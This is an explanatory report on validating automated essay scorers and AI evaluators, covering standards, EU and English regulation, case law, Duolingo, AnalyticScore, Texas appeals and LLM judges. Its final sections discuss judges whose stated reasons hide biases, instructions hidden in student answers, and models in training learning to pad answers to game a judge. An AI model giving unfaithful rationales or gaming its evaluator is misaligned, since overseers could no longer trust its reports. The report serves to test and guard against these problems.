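| Machine scores with human scores | QWK or correlation of at least 0.70 |
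| Machine–human agreement with human–human agreement | A loss of no more than 0.10 |
| Average machine score with average human score | A standardised difference of no more than 0.15 |
| The same averages within each group of test takers | A standardised difference of no more than 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.70 means that the machine scores account for about half of the variation in human scores, since 0.70² is 0.49. The second threshold rules out engines that meet the first but agree with human raters much less than the raters agree with each other. If two raters agree at 0.85 and the engine agrees with them at 0.73, it passes the first threshold but fails the second. An engine that reaches 0.65 on a task where raters agree at 0.60 fails the first but passes the second.

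Other developers have added stricter checks. According to Wood and colleagues, the test publisher CTB lowered the limit for the overall difference in averages to 0.12. It also checked whether exact agreement dropped by more than 5 percentage points, because it had seen engines with a high QWK that often missed the human score by one point.

The group threshold detects problems that overall agreement can miss. Bulut and colleagues describe a 2021 contest to score answers from a US national reading test. On four of the eight questions, the average difference between machine and human scores for English learners was above 0.10. It was 0.18 on one question and 0.19 on another, although the entries' average QWK on both was well above 0.70.

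Williamson and colleagues intended these thresholds as one part of an evaluation that also covers whether the engine's features match the rubric, how its scores relate to independent measures and what consequences follow from its use. They wrote the guidelines for engines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, so meeting the thresholds does not by itself show that an engine is fit to score alone. The broader checks are easy to neglect, and Bulut and colleagues note that developers typically report only one of the recommended analyses by group, the difference in averages.

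### What the thresholds do not test

If a provider shuffled the comments on 10,000 essays so that each learner got a comment written about somebody else's essay, every statistic in the table of thresholds would stay the same, because none of them depends on the comments.

Better statistics about scores don't change this. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) examine one in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. It measures how well the machine score *M* predicts *T*, the average that a response would get from endlessly many human raters:

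$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E\big[(M-T)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the engine does no better than giving every response the average score. The measure can expose weak engines that pass the usual checks. Casabianca and colleagues mention one test question with a QWK of 0.86 and a difference in averages of only 0.01, but a PRMSE of 0.25.

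On another question, which asked school students to describe a picture, ETS's c-rater engine had a PRMSE of 0.986, meaning that its scores almost perfectly predicted those a large panel of raters would have given. That is excellent evidence for the scores, but a learner told "You left out important details" would still not know whether missing details had lowered their score.

The same statistics are stronger evidence when the rater is human. In *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring*, the Center for Assessment, an American consultancy, explains that testers presume a trained rater compares the response directly with the scoring rules. Agreement between raters then checks a process that people think they understand. Machines typically learn whatever combination of features best reproduces human scores, so testers cannot presume the same of them. The presumption is not entirely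 safe for human raters either, because of the halo effect.

### Guidelines from test publishers

Several more detailed guidelines build on the Standards. In 2022, the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers issued *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment*. Bulut and colleagues report that its chapter on scoring emphasises written and spoken responses and gives more detailed advice on AI scoring than the Standards do.

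ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022) covers both human raters and automated engines, and applies to written, spoken and performance tasks. Bulut and colleagues describe it as very detailed guidance, with case studies, on collecting evidence that AI scores are valid. If a provider also comments on why a learner got a score, the comment needs separate evidence, because evidence of validity supports only the score.

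Wood and colleagues compared 16 such sources and drew ten standards from them. One is that providers should describe their engine clearly enough for people to understand how it works and whether it covers the construct. The description should include where the training essays came from, how people scored them, how the developers trained the engine, how accurate it is and how its scores combine with human ones. Wood and colleagues add that an engine shouldn't rely mainly on word count.

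For example, Wood and colleagues' 2026 ACT report on the CRASE5 engine has separate sections on training, validation, differences between groups and the codes for responses that the engine can't score normally. A school district could learn a lot about the engine from such a report, but a student would need other information to find out why an essay got a 3 for organisation.

### Ofqual on AI as the only marker

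Ofqual, the regulator of qualifications in England, has the legal power to fine exam boards and other awarding organisations that break its conditions. Under its current rules, they may not use AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark. Ofqual set out this position in 2024 and repeated it in January 2026 in a blog post, *Using AI in marking* (2026), and a working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026).

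The legal basis for barring AI as the sole marker is Ofqual's definition of an assessor. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes this definition, which describes an assessor as "a person" who uses criteria to judge a learner's attainment. Software isn't a person, so it can't be the assessor, however accurate it is. Gateway, which awards vocational qualifications, applies the rule to all its qualifications, including those that colleges mark themselves.

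The way New Zealand marks its national writing test would probably not comply, because people check only some of the scripts and the engine alone marks the rest.

Ofqual warned in a January post that if the explanations for marks are unreliable or missing, "the fundamental contract of assessment breaks down". Students can challenge a mark and get a review, but this is harder if nobody can say how software arrived at the mark. Rescoring, which Texas offers for its state tests, can correct a mark without explaining it.

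However, the binding rule is about who makes the judgement. If an examiner reads an essay, agrees with the 3 that a language model suggested and sends the student the model's comments, the mark may well comply because a person has judged the essay. But the comments may explain neither the model's 3 nor the examiner's decision to accept it. Ofqual sees more promise in using AI to check human marking and train new markers. These uses avoid much of this difficulty because a person still decides the mark and gives the reasons for it.

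### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra obligations on uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. These include evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning. An engine that scores essays in schools is therefore normally high-risk.

The Act makes exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Its introduction gives the example of software that checks grades a teacher has already given for departures from the teacher's usual pattern. An engine that only flags human scores for a second look might qualify for an exception, but one whose own score counts probably would not.

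Three groups of obligations affect score justifications:

- **The provider** must keep technical documentation and give the school instructions that cover the system's accuracy and, where applicable, its ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and interpret its output correctly.
- **The school or exam body** must tell students that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them.
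- **The school or exam body** must also, on request, give a student a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right, in Article 86, applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the student considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, so having a teacher confirm each score would not remove the right to an explanation. But it is unclear how much an explanation must contain. A school could write that software proposed the grade, a teacher confirmed it, and the main elements were content and organisation. If the score had mostly depended on length, this would be misleading, and a student could argue that it was not a "meaningful" explanation. A school that had only the vendor's general documentation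 might not realise its explanation was wrong.

The high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as educational scoring. The delay covers the part of the Act that defines and regulates high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different part but depends on that definition, so a student would probably find it hard to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

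### Nowak and the right to see an examiner's comments

European data-protection law already gives exam candidates a right of access to their written answers and the examiner's comments on them, although national law can restrict it. The right follows from *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), in which the EU Court of Justice held that both are personal data. The case concerned Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script.

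The ruling doesn't oblige an examiner to write comments. If an engine produces only a score, the candidate can't use the right of access to make the provider write a rationale. But if a language model writes one and the provider stores it, the Court's reasoning suggests the candidate can ask for it, since the text is an assessment of their performance.

The Court also considered when candidates could have exam data corrected. They might be able to if someone had mixed up the scripts, or if the comments did not accurately record the examiner's evaluation, but they can't use this right to improve their answers after the exam.

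That last example is close to a requirement of faithfulness. An examiner who failed an answer for poor calculations but blamed its structure in the comments would have left an inaccurate record. The same argument could apply to a model if its rationale cites poor organisation when length determined the score. But the Court had in mind a human examiner, whose evaluation is a recognisable act of judgement. A student's lawyer could argue that the example extends to software, but this is not settled law, and the student would need evidence of how the model had reached the score.

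### Dun & Bradstreet and the procedure actually applied

The strongest requirement comes from a credit case in which an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. EU data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer wanted to know what she was owed under that rule.

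In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The company couldn't meet this obligation by giving her a complicated formula, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

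That is a counterfactual explanation. Since exam answers are personal data under *Nowak*, the same approach could work for an essay score. Publishing e-rater's ten features and their weights would probably not satisfy the Court, since few students could work out what they meant for their own essays. It would be much better to tell a student that correcting the four underlined verbs would have raised the score by about 0.1 points. A fluent paragraph describing a typical level-3 essay would fail if the engine had not scored the essay that way.

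A language-model scorer is a harder case. The provider can truthfully say that it gave the model the essay and a rubric and asked for a score, but this explains very little about the result. The model's own rationale is more specific, but without testing, the provider doesn't know whether it describes how the model produced the score. The provider could also have the model score edited versions of the essay and tell the student how the edits affected the score, which would be both specific and true.

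Companies can't avoid the obligation simply by calling their algorithm a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. This could help with the dilemma of disclosure, because an authority could check an explanation against the scoring engine without publishing details that would help people game the engine.

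The ruling applies only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects, so it probably doesn't cover a practice score, or an exam mark that a human examiner has genuinely decided. But a test company can still be covered when a university makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on that score.

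### The rules compared

In this table, "documentation" means evidence about the system as a whole, and "notice" means telling people that a system is in use. The first six rows are professional standards and guidelines, and the rest are binding law or regulation.

| Rule | Evidence or information required | Does it require faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard 1.12** | Theory or data for claims about how scorers work | Yes, but only if the provider's case depends on such claims |
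| **Standard 1.14** | Evidence that trait scores are reliable and distinct, and that gaps between them mean something | No, documentation, unless a reviewer also questions the trait's label |
| **Standard 4.19** | A description of responses at each level and the basis for the algorithm | No, documentation |
| **Standard 6.11** | The sources, empirical basis and limitations of automatic comments | On a strict reading; otherwise documentation |
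| **Williamson and colleagues' thresholds** | Agreement with human scores, overall and by group | No, documentation |
| **Guidelines from ETS and the test publishers' bodies** | Detailed evidence that scores are valid | No, mainly documentation |
| **Ofqual's conditions (England)** | A person's judgement in marking | No, human involvement |
| **AI Act, duties of providers (from December 2027)** | Technical records, instructions and a design that allows human oversight | No, documentation |
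| **AI Act, duty to inform students (from December 2027)** | A statement that the school uses the system | No, notice |
| **AI Act, Article 86 (in practice, probably from December 2027)** | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unsettled, but more than notice |
| ***Nowak* (EU)** | Access to stored answers and comments, and correction of inaccurate ones | Arguably, for comments that misrecord the evaluation |
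| ***Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (EU)** | An intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied | Yes, for solely automated decisions with significant effects |

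## Deploying an AI evaluator that explains its own scores

In the EU, a company that scores people automatically may have to explain the procedure it actually applied. This is much easier if the company plans for explanations before it builds or buys an evaluator, because the design determines how much it will have to test:

| Design | Why the stated reasons might be faithful | What still needs testing |
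|---|---|---|
| **Compute the score from the reasons** | The score is a calculation based on them | Whether each part measures what its name suggests |
| **Write the reasons separately from the score** | Nothing in the design makes them faithful | Everything the reasons imply about the score |
| **Give a score without reasons** | There are no stated reasons | The score itself |

### Duolingo's decomposed writing scorer

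The Duolingo English Test, which many universities accept for admission, uses the first design. AI scores every answer. According to Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026), the writing engine evaluates content, coherence, grammar and vocabulary, and the speaking engine also evaluates fluency and pronunciation.

The overall score is easy to explain because it is the average of four subscores. Someone who gets 90 for listening, 100 for speaking, 110 for reading and 120 for writing has an overall score of 105. If they ask why it isn't higher, "your listening score brought down the average" is a faithful answer.

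Explaining the 120 for writing is harder. Nitin Madnani, Phoebe Mulcaire and Danwei Cai describe Duolingo's approach in a 2026 report, *Scoring Writing & Speaking on the Duolingo English Test*, which *Inside the Scorer* summarises. The engine divides writing ability into parts and computes features for each. A language model may supply some of these features, but each of its ratings can affect the score through only one part. Duolingo can therefore measure how much each part contributed. Madnani and colleagues object that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability".

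A language model has less influence when its rating is only part of the score. Suppose coherence makes up 25 per cent of the writing score, and a language model's rating makes up 40 per cent of coherence. If the model rates an essay two points too low, the writing score falls by 2 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.2 points. If the model gave the whole score, the same mistake would lower it by two points.

The design controls where the rating enters the score, but not what the rating responds to. If verb errors lower the model's rating of coherence, they affect the score twice, once under the wrong name. When researchers steered base models, pushing along the direction for one criterion raised scores almost as much as pushing along another. Duolingo's models have had further training and give narrower ratings, so they may do better, but a provider should check. It could damage one quality of an essay at a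 time and see which parts of the score change, perhaps with these results:

| Damage to the essay | Grammar score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| **Verb errors added** | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| **Sentences shuffled** | 0.0 | −0.9 |

Here disorder lowers the coherence score, but verb errors also lower it substantially. A learner with a low coherence score might therefore need to work on verbs.

Duolingo reports that its engines agree with human scores about 85 per cent of the time, roughly as often as two people agree. The significance of that figure depends on how close two scores must be to count as agreement, and it is evidence only about the scores. The guide also contains 18 real answers, each with its score and a commentary explaining it. A commentary is faithful only if it reflects what the engine computed for that answer, but a teacher who saw only the answer and its total score could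 write an equally convincing one.

Answers that are off topic, very repetitive or nearly empty get very low scores. If a separate filter causes the low score, the candidate needs to be told, since a comment about weak vocabulary would hide the real reason.

Designing a test around what software can score may also narrow the test. Cushing (2025), in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, argues that Duolingo's commitment to automated questions and scoring limits how fully its test can represent academic English. Duolingo's rival ETS published the report and has an interest in its conclusion, but the risk applies to any decomposed scorer. An explanation can be completely faithful to a score even when the score leaves out part of the skill.

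### AnalyticScore and its cost in accuracy

AnalyticScore, Kim and colleagues' system for scoring short answers, goes further because people can check and replace the individual judgements behind a score. Its design follows four principles. Explanations should be faithful. Features should be grounded, meaning that people can understand them and find them in the student's work. The calculation should be traceable through clearly defined steps, and those steps should be interchangeable, so that a person could do any of them and substitute their own result.

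As described earlier, a language model marks whether each of up to 15 statements is present, partly present or absent. The model reasons in writing before it gives a mark, but the system discards this text and does not present it as an explanation. It repeats the marking until one mark has come up three times. The score then depends on a sum:

$$\eta = \sum_i w_{i,\,f(r,c_i)}$$

Here *f* is the mark for statement *c* in response *r*, and *w* is the weight for that mark. The response gets score *j* if η is at least the threshold for *j* but below the next one.

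One of the test questions asks how pandas and koalas are similar and how both differ from pythons. With invented weights, the calculation for one answer might be:

| Statement | Partly present | Present | This answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pandas and koalas each eat mainly one plant** | 0.5 | 1.2 | Present: 1.2 |
| **Pythons eat many kinds of animal** | 0.4 | 1.0 | Partly present: 0.4 |
| **Pandas and koalas are specialists** | 0.6 | 1.3 | Absent: 0 |

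The sum is 1.6. If a score of 1 requires 0.8 and a score of 2 requires 2.0, the answer gets a 1. A student who believes the remark about pythons was complete can challenge the mark it received, without anyone having to argue about what happened inside a neural network. If a teacher agrees, the sum becomes 2.2 and the score rises to 2.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on ten questions from a public collection of American school answers. This table compares its QWK with that of the most accurate opaque scorer for each group of questions:

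| | AnalyticScore | Best opaque scorer | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Science (5 questions)** | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| **Reading, informational texts (3)** | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| **Reading, literature (2)** | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| **All ten** | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The average loss of 0.06 raises disagreement relative to chance from 0.22 to 0.28, or by about a quarter. By the published figures, AnalyticScore meets both of Williamson and colleagues' thresholds for agreement with human raters on two of the ten questions. The opaque scorer with the best average meets both on five, so neither would be ready to score this whole test alone.

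AnalyticScore looks better when compared with the easiest alternative, which is to give a language model the rubric and some scored examples and ask for a score. GPT-4.1 prompted this way averaged only 0.63. An organisation that wants explained scores and has many human-scored answers could therefore gain both accuracy and a faithful explanation by switching from simple prompting to this design.

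The marks themselves can be wrong. To check them, seven people marked 50 pairs of answers and statements in each of the three groups. Of the low-cost models, a specially trained Llama 3.1 8B best matched their majority verdict, with a QWK of about 0.90 for science, 0.72 for informational texts and 0.81 for literature. Agreement was much worse on "partly present", which even people found ambiguous. The reported margins of error, about 0.01, are implausibly small for 50 pairs.

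Training that Llama model on 10,000 marks from a larger model raised the system's average QWK from 0.58 to 0.71. The Llama model is small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers, so students' answers can stay private. It also won't change unless the organisation changes it, so earlier tests of the model will still apply.

The weights come from a regression on human scores, and nothing in the formula guarantees that they make educational sense. A statement only partly present in an answer could earn more than one fully present, so someone should inspect the weights. The method has also been demonstrated only on answers of one to five sentences, scored mainly for content, and it's hard to see how a list of 15 statements could capture the organisation of an essay. Kim and colleagues think the approach could extend to computer programs, where the features might include loops and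 other recognisable patterns.

### When to write reasons separately or leave them out

For essays, job interviews and other complex work, an organisation may be unable to list everything that should count. It can use a more accurate but opaque scorer and have a language model write the reasons, but it has to test those reasons, and do so again whenever either model changes. Using AnalyticScore to explain another engine's scores would create the same problem, because its explanation would be faithful to its own score and might have nothing to do with the other engine's.

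If the organisation can't afford these tests, the honest choice is to give scores without reasons. It can still offer advice, as long as it doesn't present the advice as the reason for the score. If people have a legal right to an explanation, it can tell them how edits to their work change the score.

### A procedure for deployment

1. **State the claim.** Write down what each kind of rationale implies about the score. "Poor organisation lowered your score" needs less evidence than "poor organisation lowered your score most". "A conclusion would have earned you a 4" is a prediction, which the organisation can check by adding conclusions to a sample of essays.
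2. **Set the pass mark.** Before testing, decide what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable. A practice website might tolerate one misleading comment in ten. An exam that decides who can work as a nurse should be stricter.
3. **Test the version that people will use.** Keep the same model, prompt and settings, and draw real cases at random. Use counterfactual tests on the causes that the rationales name and on likely causes that they omit, such as length. Test attempts at gaming separately, because a random sample will contain few of them.
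4. **Document the limits.** Record which tasks, languages and groups of people the tests covered, and which claims failed. Kim and colleagues warn that even an interpretable scorer can create false confidence if nobody actually audits it.
5. **Label the rationale.** Tell people whether they are reading a calculation, a tested explanation or untested advice.
6. **Monitor.** Repeat the tests after any change to the model or prompt, and on a regular schedule in case the responses have changed. An organisation that rents its model from another company also needs to know when that company updates it.
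7. **Offer an appeal.** Let people challenge both the score and the reason, and have someone who can change the result read the original work.

Documentation needs updating as the evaluator changes. Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues (2025) call their technical manual, *Duolingo English Test*, "a living document" and date its last update. The manual reports evidence on validity, reliability and fairness. *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards* (Burstein, 2025) groups Duolingo's principles for using AI under four headings, one of which is accountability and transparency. An organisation can make such a principle testable by adding the pass marks and results for its evaluator's rationales.

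The label should depend on the evidence:

| What the organisation has established | Suitable label |
|---|---|
| The score is a calculation from the listed parts | "How we calculated your score" |
| Comments about causes passed the tests | "Likely reasons for your score", with a link to the results |
| Comments fit the work, but nobody has tested them as causes | "Suggestions for improvement. These may not explain your score." |
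| The text is the same for everyone at that level | "What work at this level is usually like" |

### How many cases to test

Suppose that an organisation wants to show that fewer than 5 per cent of its rationales fail. If the true failure rate were exactly 5 per cent, the chance of finding no failures in *n* random cases would be 0.95 to the power *n*. For 59 cases,

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

so a clean result would be unlikely if the failure rate were 5 per cent or more. After 59 cases without a failure, the organisation can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 5 per cent of its rationales fail. To support a limit of 1 per cent in the same way, it would need 299 cases without a failure.

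A good evaluator can easily fail such a strict test. If only 1 per cent of its rationales are wrong, it still has a 45 per cent chance of at least one failure in 59 cases. Allowing a few failures in a larger sample gives the same assurance and makes an unlucky result less likely:

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if 1% of rationales fail |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 59 | 55% |
| **1** | 93 | 76% |
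| **2** | 124 | 87% |

The organisation has to choose one of these rows before testing begins. If it tests 59 cases, finds a failure and then decides to test 34 more, it has given itself a second chance to pass, and the stated confidence no longer holds.

The result also depends on how well the test detects failures. If it detects only half of the unfaithful rationales, 59 clean cases support a limit of about 10 per cent, not 5. The result applies only to the kind of cases in the sample, so an organisation that wants to make the same claim about native speakers and learners of English needs 59 cases from each group.

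Counting failures works best when a single case gives a clear answer, as when a rationale quotes a sentence that isn't in the essay. It is harder to tell from one case whether a rationale gives the real cause of a score, because the same essay can get different scores each time. The organisation can count a rationale as a failure if fixing the problem it names doesn't raise the essay's average over several scorings by a set amount. If those averages still vary too much, the organisation needs to compare the effects of fixing named and unnamed problems across the whole sample, as in the invented audit.

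### Appeals in Texas

In December 2023, Texas began using an automated engine to score written answers on its state tests, known as STAAR, with people reviewing about a quarter of the scores. Schools can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports a steep rise in requests for the reading tests:

| Spring | Requests |
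|---|---|
| **2024** | 2,758 |
| **2025** | 21,620 |
| **2026** | 64,489 |

In 2026, the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores after these reviews. Computers had originally scored 58 per cent of them and people the rest.

Schools did not choose tests for rescoring at random, so dividing 13,300 by 64,489 does not show that about 21 per cent of scores were wrong. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises Menchaca's story, a district pays $50 for each requested rescore that leaves the score unchanged, so districts have a reason to pick answers that look underscored. One district reviewed its students' scores and decided not to submit any. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests, and 34 per cent came back with higher scores.

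The state also automatically rescored longer answers, free of charge, when a student was one point below the next performance level. If the 13,300 includes some of those, fewer than 21 per cent of requests succeeded.

The 58 per cent doesn't show whether the computer or the human scorers made more mistakes, because the published figures don't include how many of the rescored tests each had scored first. Assuming for simplicity that all the raised scores came from requests, two possible mixes give opposite answers:

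| Share of requests first scored by computer | Computer scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 16% | 35% |
| **50%** | 24% | 17% |

If the mix was like that of the whole test, about 75 per cent, human scores were raised about twice as often as computer scores. That wouldn't prove people were worse scorers, since they may have scored the harder answers.

A raised score also isn't always a corrected mistake, because two careful raters can reasonably give the same answer different scores. And no school would pay to find out that a student's score was too high, so appeals reveal little about such errors.

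The official figure for all tests has the opposite weakness and can't be the error rate either, because nearly all the answers it covers were never rescored. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests, and fewer than 0.5 per cent of the written answers had their scores changed, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). To estimate the engine's error rate, Texas would need to have two people score a random sample of the answers the engine scored, without knowing its scores or whether anyone had appealed.

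Another Texas review in 2026 illustrates why an organisation shouldn't rely on appeals to find scoring mistakes. Experts checked very short typed answers, such as single words, for correct responses that the original scoring rules had missed. The review covered more than 1.6 million exams and helped students whose schools hadn't asked for one. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students got extra credit. An official gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". The automated scoring engine had not scored any of these answers, so they are not evidence against it.

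Appeals do not reach all students equally. Bot Mutiny reports that just over 250 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks requested rescoring. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributes the increase in requests to growing awareness of the process. A student's chance of a higher score may therefore depend on whether their district knows about rescoring and can risk the fees.

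A state spokesperson estimated that having people score everything would take four to five times as many human scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Checking random samples and making appeals free for students would be a cheaper improvement. If the evaluator also gives reasons, the person handling the appeal should record whether the stated reason was wrong, the score was wrong, or both. A count of changed scores would leave out cases where the score was right but the stated reason was wrong.

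### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, and companies can use them to assess job applications, customer service calls or employees' reports. These evaluations usually include reasons, so the same procedure applies.

The 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier give little reason to assume that a judge's explanations reveal its biases. The speech judge's rationales did not mention loudness, and reasoning models seldom mentioned a hint they had used, but graders' rationales often revealed an instruction hidden in a student's answer. Whether an explanation reveals an influence seems to depend on the influence and the model, so finding that a judge's explanations reveal one bias is weak evidence that they will reveal another.

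None of these results shows whether judges' explanations mention a preference for longer text. To test that, a developer first has to establish that the preference exists, because longer answers may score higher by meeting more of the rubric's criteria, as in the grading experiment described earlier.

The developer could take 200 pairs of answers that the judge has already compared and in which it preferred the shorter one. An editor then pads the losing answer with sentences that add nothing, and the judge compares the pairs again. To measure chance, the judge also compares the unchanged pairs a second time. The results might be:

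| Second comparison | Verdicts that switched |
|---|---|
| **Unchanged pairs** | 10 |
| **Losing answer padded** | 40 |

Padding probably caused about 30 of the 40 switches. Suppose only six of the 40 new rationales mention length. Even if all six belong to switches that padding caused, the other 24 of those 30 rationales, or 80 per cent, leave out the cause. A rationale that praises the padded answer as "more thorough" should count as a failure rather than an indirect mention of length, because the padding made the answer longer but not more thorough.

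Educational testing has several advantages that other uses of AI judges may lack:

| What a large test usually has | What a judge may have instead | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| **A fixed rubric** | An instruction such as "choose the better answer" | Write down what should count, so that people can tell a bias from a legitimate reason |
| **Trained human scorers** | Reviewers who disagree, or who can't check the answers | Plant known errors and see whether the verdict and the reason respond |
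| **Stable tasks** | New kinds of task every week | Sample each kind separately and retest when the mix changes |
| **A right of appeal** | People who don't know that a model judged their work | Tell them, and have a person review a random share of verdicts |

Without trained scorers, it is hard to tell whether an AI judge's verdicts are right. But counterfactual tests of its reasons don't need a correct score, because they compare the judge's verdicts before and after an edit. For example, a developer can plant an error in a long computer program, then check whether the judge's score drops and whether its rationale identifies the error.

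The lack of a rubric is harder to work around. Teachers can look up whether length is supposed to count in an essay, but the instruction "choose the better answer" doesn't specify this, and users differ in whether they want long or short answers. Until the developer decides whether length should count, a rationale such as "I preferred this answer because it was longer" may be faithful, but nobody can judge whether it gives a good reason.

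A mismatch between a judge's stated reasons and its scores matters even more when a model is trained on its verdicts. A student might submit an essay a few times, but a model in training can produce many thousands of answers and learn from every score. If padding raises the scores, the model is likely to learn to pad, even if the judge's rationales cite only accuracy and clarity. The developer should therefore track answer length during training and repeat the padding test on the newest answers.
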